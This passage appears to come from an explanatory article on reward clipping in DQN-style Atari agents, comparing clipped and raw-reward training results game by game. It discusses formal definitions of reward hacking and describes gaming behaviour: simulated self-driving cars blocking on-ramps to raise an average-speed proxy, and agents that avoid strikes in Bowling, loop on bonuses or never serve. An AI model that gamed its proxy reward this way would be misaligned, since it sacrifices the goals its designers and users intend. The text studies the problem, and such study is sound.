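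Their formal definition concerns a pair of reward functions rather than an agent. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of a policy π under the first reward function and J₂(π) for its return under the second. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

This means that the two reward functions rank the policies in opposite orders. The definition applies to the Ms. Pac-Man example if we treat the 60 decisions as the whole game, so that each plan is a complete policy. With plan B as π and plan A as π′, π has a lower clipped return J₁ (2.56 < 11.04) but a higher raw return J₂ (1,775 > 110), so the pair of reward functions is hackable.

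Skalse and colleagues also discuss a cleaning robot whose proxy reward works much like clipping. The true rewards for cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 2, but the proxy gives 1 for each room. These two reward functions are unhackable because cleaning more rooms always earns more true reward, whichever rooms they are. But if the kitchen is worth 3, cleaning it alone earns more true reward than cleaning the other two rooms (3 against 2.5), while the proxy gives more for the two rooms (2 against 1). The same reversal occurs in Ms. Pac-Man, even ignoring ghosts, because one energy pill earns 50 points and two dots earn 20, but after clipping the pill earns 1 and the dots earn 2.

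If the proxy rates a dot and a ghost the same while the true reward rates the ghost higher, that comparison alone doesn't make the pair of reward functions hackable, because this definition requires opposite rankings. But a reversal appears once the outcome depends on chance, as in the earlier choice between a certain dot and a lunge at a fourth ghost that succeeds four times in five. The dot has the higher expected clipped reward, while the lunge has the higher expected raw reward.

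Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the set of policies includes every stochastic policy, two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them rates all policies the same. The original and clipped rewards are therefore a hackable pair in any game where clipping changes the ranking of policies, unless clipping makes all policies look equal. This condition is so broad that knowing a pair is hackable is little help in predicting how a particular agent will play. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable proxy doesn't guarantee that hacking will happen.

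Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking by its results. The proxy must be positively correlated with the true reward while the agent follows a base policy, meaning some ordinary way of behaving that the designers might have had in mind. Reward hacking then occurs if a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the earlier one.

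Clipped rewards pass the correlation test in any game without losses, provided that the base policy scores on some decisions but not all. If it scores on a fraction p of its decisions and earns an average of r̄ points per decision, the covariance of the clipped and raw rewards is

r̄ − p × r̄ = r̄ × (1 − p)

which is positive, so the correlation is positive too.

The second test depends on the choice of base policy. One option is random play, which is already the zero point of the human-normalized score. In the 2013 paper by Mnih and colleagues, DQN beat random play in all seven games (by 1,705 points to 110 in Seaquest), so none of them would count as reward hacking. If the base policy were a human expert, Seaquest would count, because the expert scored 28,010. But a human expert would be a poor base policy for judging clipping, because an agent trained on raw rewards might also have fallen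 short. The paper attributes DQN's low scores in Seaquest, Q*bert and Space Invaders to the need for long-term strategies.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested a much clearer case in a traffic simulation. A few self-driving cars were supposed to reduce everyone's travel time, and their proxy reward was the average speed of all vehicles. They learned to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved freely while the cars on the ramps stood still. The true reward, which penalizes delays, fell to about −57,000, compared with −2,300 for a base policy modeled on human driving.

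In that simulation, average speed was a plausible proxy for short journeys until the cars learned to raise it without shortening journeys. DQN's designers, by contrast, replaced the reward deliberately, described the change in both papers, and warned that it could hurt the agent's performance. When an agent eats dots while blue ghosts wander nearby, its behavior is a predictable result of the clipping rule rather than a loophole the agent found.

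The self-driving cars were also just maximizing the reward they received, but their designers and DQN's differed in what they knew. It is therefore more accurate to call clipping a deliberately misspecified training reward than to call DQN's behavior reward hacking. The formal definition by Skalse and colleagues still applies to the clipped reward and the game score, since disclosing the substitution doesn't make them agree.

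## Experiments that train the same agent with and without clipping

The formula for the clipped return shows that an agent can prefer the less valuable of two options. In 2016, van Hasselt and colleagues tested how many points an agent loses this way over a whole game, and whether it could learn from raw rewards at all. They expected scores to drop if they simply switched clipping off, because no single step size would suit every game, and they expected Pop-Art to recover much of the loss.

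### Double DQN on 57 games

"Learning values across many orders of magnitude" compared the same three versions of Double DQN whose gradients it measured: one with reward and error clipping, one with neither, and one with Pop-Art in place of both. Each version trained separately on each of the 57 games for 200 million frames.

The test score for each game was the best-performing agent's average raw score over 100 episodes of up to 30 minutes, in which the agent took a random action 1% of the time.

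Pop-Art keeps a running average μ of the targets and a running measure σ of their spread. The network outputs a small number n, and the Q-value is σ × n + μ. When a large target arrives, Pop-Art first updates μ and σ, then adjusts the last layer so that every Q-value stays the same. If μ goes from 20 to 50 and σ from 10 to 100, an output of 1.5 becomes −0.15, and the Q-value stays at 35. The network then learns from the new target, and dividing by the larger σ keeps the error small. The agent still ranks actions by their raw return, because the conversion from n to Q-value is the same for every action.

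With raw rewards and Pop-Art, Double DQN did at least as well as the clipped version in 32 of the 57 games. On the human-normalized scale, the median difference was +0.4 percentage points, and the published mean difference was +34. The median hides very large changes in individual games:

| Game | Random play | Human tester | Clipped | Raw rewards with Pop-Art |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centipede | 2,091 | 12,017 | 5,409 | 49,066 |
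| Gopher | 258 | 2,413 | 14,841 | 56,218 |
| Atlantis | 12,850 | 29,028 | 106,056 | 340,076 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,188 | 98 | 1,172 |
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,668 | 309,942 | 56,287 |
| Star Gunner | 664 | 10,250 | 60,142 | 589 |
| Wizard of Wor | 564 | 4,757 | 7,492 | 483 |
| Chopper Command | 811 | 7,388 | 5,809 | 775 |

The median and the count of 32 games match the paper's raw scores, but the mean doesn't. Recomputing it from those scores gives about −256 percentage points instead of +34. Nearly all of the difference comes from Video Pinball, where the human tester beat random play by only 1,411 points. Dividing the Pop-Art agent's loss of about 254,000 points by that small gap gives a drop of almost 18,000 percentage points. Using 0 as the random score for this game reproduces the published +34, which may explain the discrepancy.

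Neither mean represents the typical game well. Without Video Pinball the mean is about +60, but almost all of that comes from Gopher (+1,920) and Atlantis (+1,446), and the other 54 games average close to zero. The median is more informative, and it suggests that removing clipping made little difference for games in the middle of the range.

### What changed besides the reward

Besides learning from unclipped rewards, the second agent in the table uses Pop-Art, which changes how the network learns, and has no error clipping. There was a good reason to remove both kinds of clipping together, because error clipping on raw rewards pulls Q-values away from the mean, as the ghost-hunt example showed. But a change in score could come from the reward, from Pop-Art or from the missing error clipping.

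The version with neither clipping nor Pop-Art could have helped separate these causes. Van Hasselt and colleagues measured its gradients but did not include it in their score table. The table's clipped scores come from a 2016 paper by Wang and colleagues on another variant of DQN, not from new training runs. Each agent has one score per game, with no measure of how much a second training run might have differed.

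Fishing Derby shows that these other causes can matter. Dann and Thangarajah split rewards into parts by size and found that only the lowest part was ever active in this game, so no reward in it is larger than 1 and clipping changes nothing. Yet the score rose from 15.5 with the clipped agent to 45.1 with the Pop-Art agent, a gain of 56 points on the human-normalized scale. In Pong, where clipping also has no effect, the two agents scored almost the same (20.9 and 20.6).

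Some of the large losses also look like failures of learning. In Star Gunner, Wizard of Wor and Chopper Command, the Pop-Art agent scored below random play, which the clipped agent did not do in any of the 57 games. An agent that had learned to pursue raw rewards should beat random play, because it is maximizing the score itself, apart from the discounting and the rule that ends training episodes when a life is lost. It might still play too greedily and score less than a more careful agent, as happened in Time Pilot.

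Later results in Chopper Command support this reading. In *Observe and Look Further* (2018), Pohlen, Piot and colleagues trained an agent on raw rewards using human demonstrations, and it averaged 96,653 points. A version with a larger network averaged about 840,000. Agents can evidently play Chopper Command well with raw rewards, so the Pop-Art agent's 775 points probably reflect a problem with its training.

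The gain in Centipede may have more to do with the reward. Dann and Thangarajah note that losing a life in this game triggers a stream of small rewards. Clipping would make each of them count as much as a large one, so a clipped agent might have had less reason to stay alive. This is a conjecture, but they suspected a similar problem in their own agent, which gives small rewards extra weight in training. It did worse in Centipede than another agent trained on raw rewards, and they thought it might be overestimating the return from dying.

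### Clipping and rescaling as separate choices

Separating the effect of the reward from the effect of a method like Pop-Art requires training agents on clipped and raw rewards, each with and without the method. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) trained all four combinations in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*. Their agent, IMPALA, is an actor-critic. One part of the network, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, predicts the return so that the actor can learn which actions turned out better than expected.

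Unlike DQN, a single IMPALA network learned all 57 games at once, and during testing it had to work out from the screen which game it was playing. Pop-Art kept a separate μ and σ for each game. The scales turned out very different: with raw rewards, μ went above 2,500 in Crazy Climber but never above 15 in Bowling. These were the median human-normalized scores:

| | Clipped rewards | Raw rewards |
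|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 59.7% | 0.3% |
| IMPALA with Pop-Art | 110.7% | 107.0% |

Without clipping or Pop-Art, the agent's median performance stayed flat throughout training, which Hessel and colleagues interpret as no learning at all in at least half of the games. A badly chosen step size is unlikely to explain this, because they trained 24 copies of each agent in parallel and automatically adjusted the step size and other settings during training.

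With Pop-Art, removing clipping cost less than four points. The cost was somewhat larger, 101.5% against 93.7%, when test games began from positions that human players had reached. (The paper's text gives the raw-reward result as 101%, not the 107.0% in its table, but the drop from 110.7% is modest either way.)

Pop-Art also added 51 points while the rewards stayed clipped. Games still differ in how often they give points after clipping, and Pop-Art could correct for that difference. To check that the improvement didn't come from the extra outputs Pop-Art needs, Hessel and colleagues gave IMPALA a separate return prediction for each game without rescaling. This agent did slightly worse than the original IMPALA, with or without clipping.

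The 51-point gain suggests that some of the improvements in the 2016 experiment, which had no clipped agent with Pop-Art, could have come from Pop-Art rather than from raw rewards. But that gain came from training one network on 57 games. In that setting, games with large returns can dominate training, and Pop-Art prevents this. A network that learns only one game doesn't have this problem, so it might gain less from Pop-Art and lose less when clipping is removed.

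Sullivan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*, ran a similar comparison with a separate network for each game. They used PPO, a popular actor-critic method that limits how far each update can change the policy. They trained it three times on each of the 57 games, with and without clipping, and with and without five techniques from a more recent agent called DreamerV3. The most important of these, symlog, has the critic predict a compressed version of the return:

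symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1)

A return of 10 becomes 2.4, and one of 1,600 becomes 7.4. The agent converts predictions back before using them, so the rewards don't change.

With clipped rewards, PPO performed about equally well with and without the five techniques. With raw rewards, plain PPO did much worse. Adding the techniques recovered most of the loss, but the result was still slightly below plain PPO with clipping. Most of the recovery came from symlog, which greatly improved the raw-reward agent on its own and was the only technique whose removal from the full set hurt performance in Atari. Sullivan and colleagues conclude that clipping is "a simple and strong baseline that is hard to beat".

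PPO already had some protection against large rewards, because it standardizes the signal that trains the actor and this implementation capped the size of the gradient. Raw rewards still caused trouble, and compressing the critic's targets mostly fixed it, so the problem was probably in the critic. Sullivan and colleagues kept the software's default settings for every version, after finding that automatic tuning didn't improve the agent with all five techniques. They don't report a similar search for plain PPO on raw rewards, so better settings might have narrowed its deficit.

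IMPALA and PPO showed the same pattern. Removing clipping without replacing it greatly reduced performance, while removing it and controlling the scale in another way brought the median close to the clipped result. The R2D2 agent that Schaul and colleagues trained on raw rewards is a partial exception, since further rescaling made no meaningful difference to it. Raw rewards did not clearly raise the median above that of the best clipped agent in any of these experiments. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, describes clipping as often acceptable for learning robust behavior, but not the same as optimizing the game's score. The experiments fit that description, since the medians with and without clipping could be close even though scores in individual games changed a lot.

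### Experiments without a clipped agent

Several other studies trained agents on unclipped rewards without training matching agents on clipped rewards, so they can't measure how much clipping hurts performance. They do show how much the result depends on the method that replaces clipping.

Pohlen and colleagues left the rewards alone and compressed the Q-values with this function:

h(x) = sign(x) × (√(|x| + 1) − 1) + 0.01x

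To compute a target, the agent converts its prediction for the next state back to points, adds the raw reward and compresses the total again. Compression turns a value of 10 into 2.4 and a value of 1,600 into 55. It provably leaves the best policy unchanged in a deterministic game, where the same action in the same situation always has the same result.

When outcomes depend on chance, compression can change the agent's choice. If the lunge at a 1,600-point ghost succeeds one time in five, it is worth 320 points on average, more than a guaranteed 200 points. But its compressed outcomes average 0.2 × 55 = 11, while 200 points compress to 15.2, so the agent would take the 200 points. Training on raw rewards in this way therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent maximizes its average raw return, though the distortion is far smaller than with clipping, which would make the agent prefer even a guaranteed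 dot to the lunge.

Pohlen and colleagues removed the compression on six games and trained on raw rewards with ordinary targets. Learning stayed stable, but the scores were significantly worse. Replacing the compression with Pop-Art also gave significantly worse results overall. The researchers suggest this was because their agent learned from human demonstrations, so its training data contained large rewards before Pop-Art had time to adapt.

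The full agent beat the average human in 39 of 42 games, compared with 31 for Ape-X DQN, the agent it was built on, which clipped rewards in the usual way. But the full agent's median score was lower, at 339% against 421%. This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of clipping, because the full agent also had demonstrations, a discount factor of 0.999 instead of 0.99, and about a third as many copies of the game to learn from.

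*Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017) describes an earlier agent that also learned from human play. Its designers were concerned that clipping would give the agent no reason to prefer a reward of 25,000 to one of 10 in Private Eye, although the human players plainly did. They replaced each reward r with sign(r) × log(1 + |r|), which turns 25,000 into 10.1 and 10 into 2.4.

This resembles symlog but has a different effect because it changes the reward itself. In the earlier choice between fifteen dots and four ghosts, the dots would have a return of 26.5 and the ghosts 16.0. An agent trained on these rewards could tell a ghost from a dot but should still eat the dots, even though the ghosts earn 20 times as many points. The demonstrations might lead it to hunt ghosts anyway.

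Dann and Thangarajah compared three agents trained on raw rewards: their own Spectral DQN, an agent with Pop-Art, and an agent with the compression used by Pohlen and colleagues. They trained each agent five times on six standard games. Spectral DQN clearly beat both others in Bowling, Chopper Command and Video Pinball, lost to the compression agent in Centipede, and at least matched both in the remaining two games.

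The 2016 Pop-Art agent did far worse than the clipped agent in some games, including Chopper Command and Video Pinball. Spectral DQN did better than Pop-Art on the same raw rewards, so at least part of the gap probably came from Pop-Art itself rather than from the raw rewards. Pop-Art may have struggled in Video Pinball because rewards tend to grow during play as the player builds up a bonus multiplier.

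Spectral DQN adjusts its updates so that the parts of the reward with the largest targets don't dominate the lower layers of the network. When Dann and Thangarajah removed this adjustment and left the rewards as they were, performance collapsed in four of the six games.

They also measured how large a jump in rewards each method could handle, using easier versions of Ponglantis, where rewards normally grow about 1,000-fold when Pong gives way to Atlantis. Pop-Art still did poorly with a 100-fold jump and learned reliably only with a 10-fold jump. The compression agent could handle a jump of about 100-fold.

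In another test game, Exponential Pong, the reward for each point doubles every time the player scores, up to about a million. The Pop-Art and compression agents learned almost nothing, while Spectral DQN eventually beat the computer opponent comfortably. Clipping would turn every reward into +1 or −1, as in ordinary Pong, which DQN learns well. A clipped agent should therefore earn a far higher raw score than the Pop-Art and compression agents, which train on the raw score, but the test didn't include one.

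### The same games in two different agents

de la Cruz, Du and Taylor (2018), in *Pre-training with Non-Expert Human Demonstration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared clipped and raw rewards in A3C, an actor-critic agent that learns from several copies of a game at once. The raw-reward version used the compression function h. They trained each version four times on six games, for 200 million frames each time.

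They then repeated the comparison with agents whose networks had first learned to predict the actions of a non-expert human player. This pre-training didn't use rewards, so it gave the clipped and raw agents the same start. All six games also appear in the 2016 experiment, which makes it possible to compare the results game by game. Each cell gives the score with clipped rewards, then the score with raw rewards:

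| Game | Double DQN (raw version with Pop-Art) | A3C (raw version with compression) | A3C after pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 17,357 / 18,920 | 6,398 / 7,346 | 5,023 / 8,566 |
| Breakout | 419 / 344 | 400 / 391 | 406 / 398 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,711 / 4,964 | 1,980 / 2,071 | 2,515 / 3,494 |
| Name This Game | 10,616 / 15,851 | 5,776 / 7,276 | 5,869 / 7,869 |
| Pong | 20.9 / 20.6 | 19.8 / 19.8 | 20.7 / 20.0 |
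| Space Invaders | 2,526 / 2,590 | 806 / 948 | 909 / 1,032 |

In all three comparisons, raw rewards did better in the same four games and worse in Breakout, leaving out Pong, where clipping has no effect. The comparisons differ in their agents and in the methods that replaced clipping, so this agreement is some evidence that whether raw rewards help depends partly on the game. If a separate coin toss decided each result, Double DQN and the first pair of A3C agents would agree in all five games one time in 32.

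Several of the differences are too small to be strong evidence on their own. In Asterix, the first pair of A3C agents differed by about 950 points, but the standard deviation between training runs of the same agent was more than 1,000 points. The evidence is strongest in Name This Game, where raw rewards raised the score by a quarter to a half in every comparison. After pre-training, the difference in that game was 2,000 points, with standard deviations below 200.

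de la Cruz and colleagues describe the raw-reward agent as better in five of the six games before pre-training. Their numbers support four, because in Breakout its final score and its average over the whole of training were both slightly lower.

Pong is a check on the method because the rewards were the same for both agents, so any difference must come from the compression or from chance. Both agents finished at 19.8 points, but the one with compression learned more slowly and earned 24% less over the whole of training. De la Cruz and colleagues think this is because compression shrinks Pong's already small rewards, turning a value of 1 into 0.42. After pre-training, the difference over the whole of training almost disappeared. If compression also slowed learning in the other games, the comparison would understate the benefit of raw rewards there.

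In 2019, de la Cruz and colleagues added self-imitation to the clipped and raw-reward versions of A3C and trained each three times on Ms. Pac-Man and Pong. Self-imitation trains an agent to repeat past actions that led to a higher return than it had predicted. It helped the clipped agent in both games, but the raw-reward agent with self-imitation did best, with a large improvement in Ms. Pac-Man. The two changes may reinforce each other, because an agent that gets more reward for a ghost than for a dot can single out the episodes in which it caught ghosts and learn from those.

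## What clipped agents did in play

A final score doesn't show how an agent earned it. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating 160 dots earns as many points as eating the fourth ghost on one power pellet. Researchers have to watch clipped agents play to find out whether they favor frequent points over large ones, and a few have described what they saw.

### DQN's lowest scores in 2015

*Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), which introduced Gorila, a version of DQN that trains on many computers at once, reprints DQN's scores from the *Nature* experiments. The table lists the ten games where DQN did worst relative to the human tester, and then five others discussed below.

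| Game | Random play | Human tester | DQN | Human-normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,367 | 0 | 0% |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 1,788 | 2.5% |
| Gravitar | 173 | 2,672 | 307 | 5.4% |
| Frostbite | 65 | 4,335 | 328 | 6.2% |
| Asteroids | 719 | 13,157 | 1,629 | 7.3% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 15,693 | 2,311 | 13.0% |
| Bowling | 23.1 | 154.8 | 42.4 | 14.7% |
| Double Dunk | −18.6 | −15.5 | −18.1 | 16.1% |
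| Seaquest | 68 | 20,182 | 5,286 | 25.9% |
| Venture | 0 | 1,188 | 380 | 32.0% |
| River Raid | 1,339 | 13,513 | 8,316 | 57.3% |
| Bank Heist | 14 | 734 | 430 | 57.7% |
| Time Pilot | 3,568 | 5,925 | 5,947 | 100.9% |
| Kangaroo | 52 | 3,035 | 6,740 | 224% |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 31.8 | 401.2 | 1,327% |

Ms. Pac-Man came sixth from the bottom of the 49 games. Clipping is an obvious possible cause there and in Bowling, where a good player earns points in large amounts. It can't explain DQN's score of zero in Montezuma's Revenge, because the agent never found a reward to clip. DQN explores by taking random actions, and Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, consider this far from enough for most Atari games.

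The 2016 comparison of clipped Double DQN with a raw-reward version using Pop-Art gives a rough idea of how much clipping mattered in the ten lowest games. These are the human-normalized scores, based on the human results in that study, which differ from those of 2015:

| Game | Clipped | Raw rewards with Pop-Art |
|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0% | 0% |
| Private Eye | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Gravitar | 7.5% | 9.8% |
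| Frostbite | 37.9% | 79.7% |
| Asteroids | 0.0% | 4.6% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 36.2% | 70.1% |
| Bowling | 32.7% | 57.4% |
| Double Dunk | 595% | 323% |
| Seaquest | 39.0% | 25.9% |
| Venture | 8.3% | 98.7% |

The raw-reward agent did at least as well as the clipped agent in eight of these ten games, compared with 24 of the other 47. We would expect this if clipping contributed to DQN's worst results, but ten games are a small sample, and Pop-Art may have helped independently of the change in clipping. In Private Eye, Gravitar and Asteroids, the raw-reward agent still scored below 10%, so something other than clipping must have held both agents back.

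### Why Ms. Pac-Man is hard

Microsoft's *Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) Achieving super-human performance on Ms. Pac-Man* attributes the game's difficulty to the number of possible situations, which it puts at up to 10⁷⁷. In a maze with 150 dots, each either eaten or still there, the dots alone would allow 2¹⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10⁴⁵. Microsoft's researchers rule out two common explanations for a hard game, because rewards in Ms. Pac-Man are plentiful and the player can see the whole maze.

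Microsoft puts DQN's training at 800 million game interactions, four times the 200 million frames in DeepMind's released code, but both numbers are tiny compared with the number of possible game situations. DQN will almost never see the same situation twice, so it has to generalize from similar ones, which is difficult when the value of a move depends on the positions of many objects.

Microsoft's method, HRA, learns separate Q-values for each dot, ghost and fruit, then combines them to choose an action. One version reached 999,990 points, the highest score possible before the counter returns to zero, in fewer than 3,000 games. The team cites a human record of 266,330 points, about 17 times the score of DeepMind's tester.

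We can't tell from HRA's success how much clipping hurt DQN, because the two methods differ in many other ways. In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues extracted the position of each object from the screen instead of leaving the network to find it. They also added a penalty of 1,000 points for touching a dangerous ghost.

In a smaller experiment in the same paper, an agent had to collect five fruits placed at random among ten possible spots on a 10-by-10 grid. Each fruit gave a reward of 1, so clipping would have changed nothing. HRA still learned much better than DQN with an identical network. Keeping track of several objects can therefore be hard for DQN even when all rewards are the same size.

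DQN's results from unfamiliar positions also suggest that it generalized poorly. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports a second test, in which DQN took over from 100 positions in a professional player's games and was scored only on the points it earned itself. Its human-normalized score fell from 13.0% to 3.7% in Ms. Pac-Man but barely changed in Time Pilot (100.9% to 99.6%). DQN had trained on clipped rewards in both tests, so clipping alone can't explain the fall. Some positions may have been harder than the usual start, but an agent that had learned general rules for the maze should have done better.

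Microsoft's explanation and the clipping explanation can both be true. A complicated maze makes accurate Q-values hard to learn, and clipping gives the agent less reason to chase ghosts even if its Q-values are accurate. DQN's designers trained the agent on a reward that differed from the score used to judge it. Microsoft's researchers also defend this practice, because learning from the score itself may be slow or unstable.

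### Dots and ghosts

In the best-known observation of clipped play, van Hasselt and colleagues write that the clipped agent in Ms. Pac-Man "does not care more about ghosts than pellets", while the agent with raw rewards and Pop-Art "learns to actively hunt ghosts". The score rose from 2,711 with clipping to 4,964 with Pop-Art. This fits the earlier calculation, in which fifteen dots are worth more than four ghosts on clipped rewards but far less on raw ones.

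How large the improvement looks depends on which human player the agent is compared with. The agent rose from 36% to 70% when measured against the study's human score of 6,952, but the same scores would be 16% and 30% if the standard were the 2015 tester's 15,693 points. Human scores in this game vary widely. The non-expert player whose games de la Cruz and colleagues used for training scored between 4,020 and 18,241 over eight games.

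The observation is weak evidence about behavior because it consists of one sentence and a video, with no count of the ghosts either agent ate. The first half of the sentence may not describe anything the researchers saw, since it also follows directly from the clipping rule. The second half is more informative because nobody could be sure in advance that an agent with raw rewards would learn to hunt ghosts.

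The scores don't show whether the raw-reward agent's extra points came from ghosts or dots. It earned 2,252 more points per game, less than the 3,000 points for catching all four ghosts on one energy pill. One extra chase per game could account for most of the difference, but so could 225 extra dots. Counting the ghosts eaten per energy pill would show which it was.

In 2015, Gizmodo Australia gave a different explanation for DQN's lack of interest in ghosts. It said DQN couldn't learn that certain pellets make the ghosts edible, because it looked back at only the last four frames, or a fifteenth of a second. The four images actually span about a fifth of a second, because DQN sees only every fourth frame, but that is still very short.

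The Pop-Art agent is good evidence against this explanation. Van Hasselt and colleagues closely followed DQN's setup, including its discount factor of 0.99, and their agent still learned to hunt blue ghosts despite its short memory.

Gizmodo Australia also reported that DQN couldn't cross the maze safely to eat the last dots. A short horizon is a more plausible cause than clipping, because a dot on the far side of the maze loses much of its value to discounting. Clipping explains the failure poorly because the last dots still count as much as any others, and eating them brings a new maze full of dots.

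Later clipped agents did much better in Ms. Pac-Man. Toromanoff and colleagues trained Rainbow-IQN, which combines many improvements to DQN but still clips rewards. It scored 6,091, more than the raw-reward agent of 2016, and a version that collected about six times as much experience scored 9,901. Their games had no time limit and differed in other rules, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, they suggest that clipping wasn't the only thing limiting the clipped 2016 agent's score, and that better learning methods could raise it without restoring the true value of a ghost.

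### The mothership in Time Pilot

In Time Pilot, an aerial shooting game, raw rewards led to a lower score than clipped rewards. Van Hasselt and colleagues report that the raw-reward agent, which used Pop-Art, learned to shoot a mothership quickly, earning many points and advancing to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved. It scored 8,339 (287% on the human-normalized scale), while the raw-reward agent scored 4,870 (78%).

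Time Pilot deserves as much weight as Ms. Pac-Man, because the evidence comes from the same experiment and is equally brief. In both games, the raw-reward agent went for the large reward and the clipped agent didn't, as the reward formula predicts, but this difference had opposite effects on the score in the two games.

Van Hasselt and colleagues explain the lower score partly by the agents' short horizon. Over a whole game, shooting many small targets is safer and earns more, but most of that benefit comes too late to affect the agents' choices much. For the raw-reward agent, the mothership may have been like the fourth ghost in the earlier example, which was worth dying for under raw rewards but not under clipped ones.

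This account is plausible, but van Hasselt and colleagues didn't test it by training an agent with a longer horizon. The next level might also have been harder, and the agent might have learned less well with Pop-Art than with clipping in this game. It probably didn't fail to learn completely, though. It had learned a clear strategy and beat random play by 1,302 points, whereas the agent in Star Gunner scored below random play.

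The clipped agent played well even though it ignored the size of rewards, scoring 3,110 points more than the human player in the 2016 study. Gorila also scored well, reaching 10,659 points in games of only five minutes. Van Hasselt and colleagues imply that Gorila used clipping too, since they say that all earlier versions of DQN did.

### Breakout in bricks

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Mnih and colleagues highlight it as a game where DQN found a fairly long-term strategy. The agent first digs a tunnel at the side of the wall, then sends the ball through it to bounce around above the wall and clear many bricks by itself.

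In the trace mentioned earlier, the predicted value rises from about 17 to above 23 with the breakthrough. A brick in Breakout is worth 1, 4 or 7 points depending on its row, but each counted as 1 in training, so the predicted value is a discounted count of bricks rather than points.

A value of 17 corresponds to clearing about 2.5 bricks a second indefinitely, and a value of 23 to about 3.5. The agent therefore predicted that it would clear bricks faster after the breakthrough, but Mnih and colleagues don't compare these predictions with the number of bricks it went on to clear.

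DQN never learned that the 7-point bricks at the top were worth more, so the tunnel isn't a sign that it understood which bricks were valuable. With clipped rewards, the tunnel is attractive simply because it lets the agent hit many bricks in quick succession. The agent also gives up little reward by digging it, since every brick it removes along the way earns a reward of 1.

The tunnel would be worth even more with raw rewards, because it leads to the most valuable bricks. An agent that digs one could therefore be maximizing either bricks or points. The strategy does show that an agent trained to count rewards can find a plan with several steps, provided the benefit comes soon enough.

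Clipping probably lowers scores little in Breakout because the supply of bricks is limited. A full wall has 108 bricks, and an agent that clears it gets 432 points regardless of the order in which it hits the bricks. DQN averaged 401 points in 2015. In the 2016 experiment, the clipped agent scored 419 and the raw-reward agent 344, so learning the true value of each brick brought no visible benefit.

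### Bowling without strikes

In Bowling, clipping can reward a worse throw more than a better one. Toromanoff and colleagues write that their agent learned to avoid strikes, which knock down all ten pins with the first ball of a turn, and spares, which clear the rest with the second.

Clipping gives an agent a reason to avoid strikes in Bowling. Each turn allows two balls, but a strike ends the turn after one. If the score changes after each ball, knocking down one pin with each earns two clipped rewards, while a strike earns only one. Over ten turns, an agent could collect 20 clipped rewards while scoring 20 points. Toromanoff and colleagues describe the perfect game as leading to a single reward of 300, which clipping would reduce to 1.

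Scores from other experiments fit this description. Under the usual rules, a game without strikes or spares scores at most 90 points, from nine pins in each of ten turns. DQN averaged 42.4 points in 2015 and clipped Double DQN averaged 68.1 in 2016, and both averages are possible without strikes or spares. The Pop-Art agent averaged 102.1, so it must have made some.

This is stronger evidence than the Ms. Pac-Man scores, where extra dots could explain the whole improvement. But a clipped agent might miss strikes because it has had little reason to improve its aim. Toromanoff and colleagues say the agent avoided strikes, which suggests more than poor aim, but they don't report counts of strikes or missed opportunities that would distinguish avoidance from poor aim.

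Skiing is harder to interpret. Its score is negative and based on the time taken, with penalties for missed gates, so closer to zero is better. In 2016, the clipped agent scored −9,022, much better than the raw-reward agent's −13,585, while the human player scored −4,337. Van Hasselt and colleagues don't describe how either agent skied, so we can't tell whether clipping led to a better strategy or the raw-reward agent, which used Pop-Art, failed to learn.

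### Loops and wasted fuel

Toromanoff and colleagues also describe strange play that clipping may not have caused. In Bank Heist, bonuses reappeared whenever their agent changed levels. Once the agent learned to exploit this, it kept collecting the same bonus for the rest of training. They saw very similar loops in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham.

Such a loop suits an agent that counts rewards, but an agent with raw rewards might also settle for a reliable bonus if it never finds anything better. Toromanoff and colleagues list these loops separately from clipping. They say the agent fails to leave the first level of Kangaroo mainly because it explores poorly, and that clipping might make the problem worse by hiding the size of any larger rewards on later levels.

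The 2016 scores don't suggest that clipping was the main cause. With raw rewards and Pop-Art, the score was 7% higher in Bank Heist, 1% higher in Kangaroo and 23% higher in Krull, but 16% lower in Tutankham. If clipping alone had kept agents in these loops, removing it should have raised scores more consistently. This evidence is indirect, because nobody reported whether the 2016 agents played in loops.

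In Kangaroo, too, a high score can come from a narrow strategy. In 2015, DQN scored more than twice as much as the human tester. If it played like the later agent, it could have done so without leaving the first level.

In River Raid, the player flies a plane that needs fuel. Shooting a fuel container earns points immediately, while collecting it lets the player fly for longer. The agents Toromanoff and colleagues watched did not treat fuel as useful and soon died. The researchers blame the agents' lack of the background knowledge that human players have.

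With the original rewards restored, the agent would still have an incentive to shoot the fuel container, because shooting it would bring points at once and the benefit of collecting it would come later. In 2016, the raw-reward agent scored less than the clipped one in River Raid (12,531 against 14,885). A longer horizon would address the problem more directly, because the agent could give more weight to the points it would earn with a full tank.

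Some agents learn to avoid playing. Toromanoff and colleagues found that early random play in Tennis loses far more points than it wins, so agents learn not to serve. An agent that never serves scores 0, which beats the 2015 tester's average of −8.9.

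## Who still clips rewards and how scores are reported

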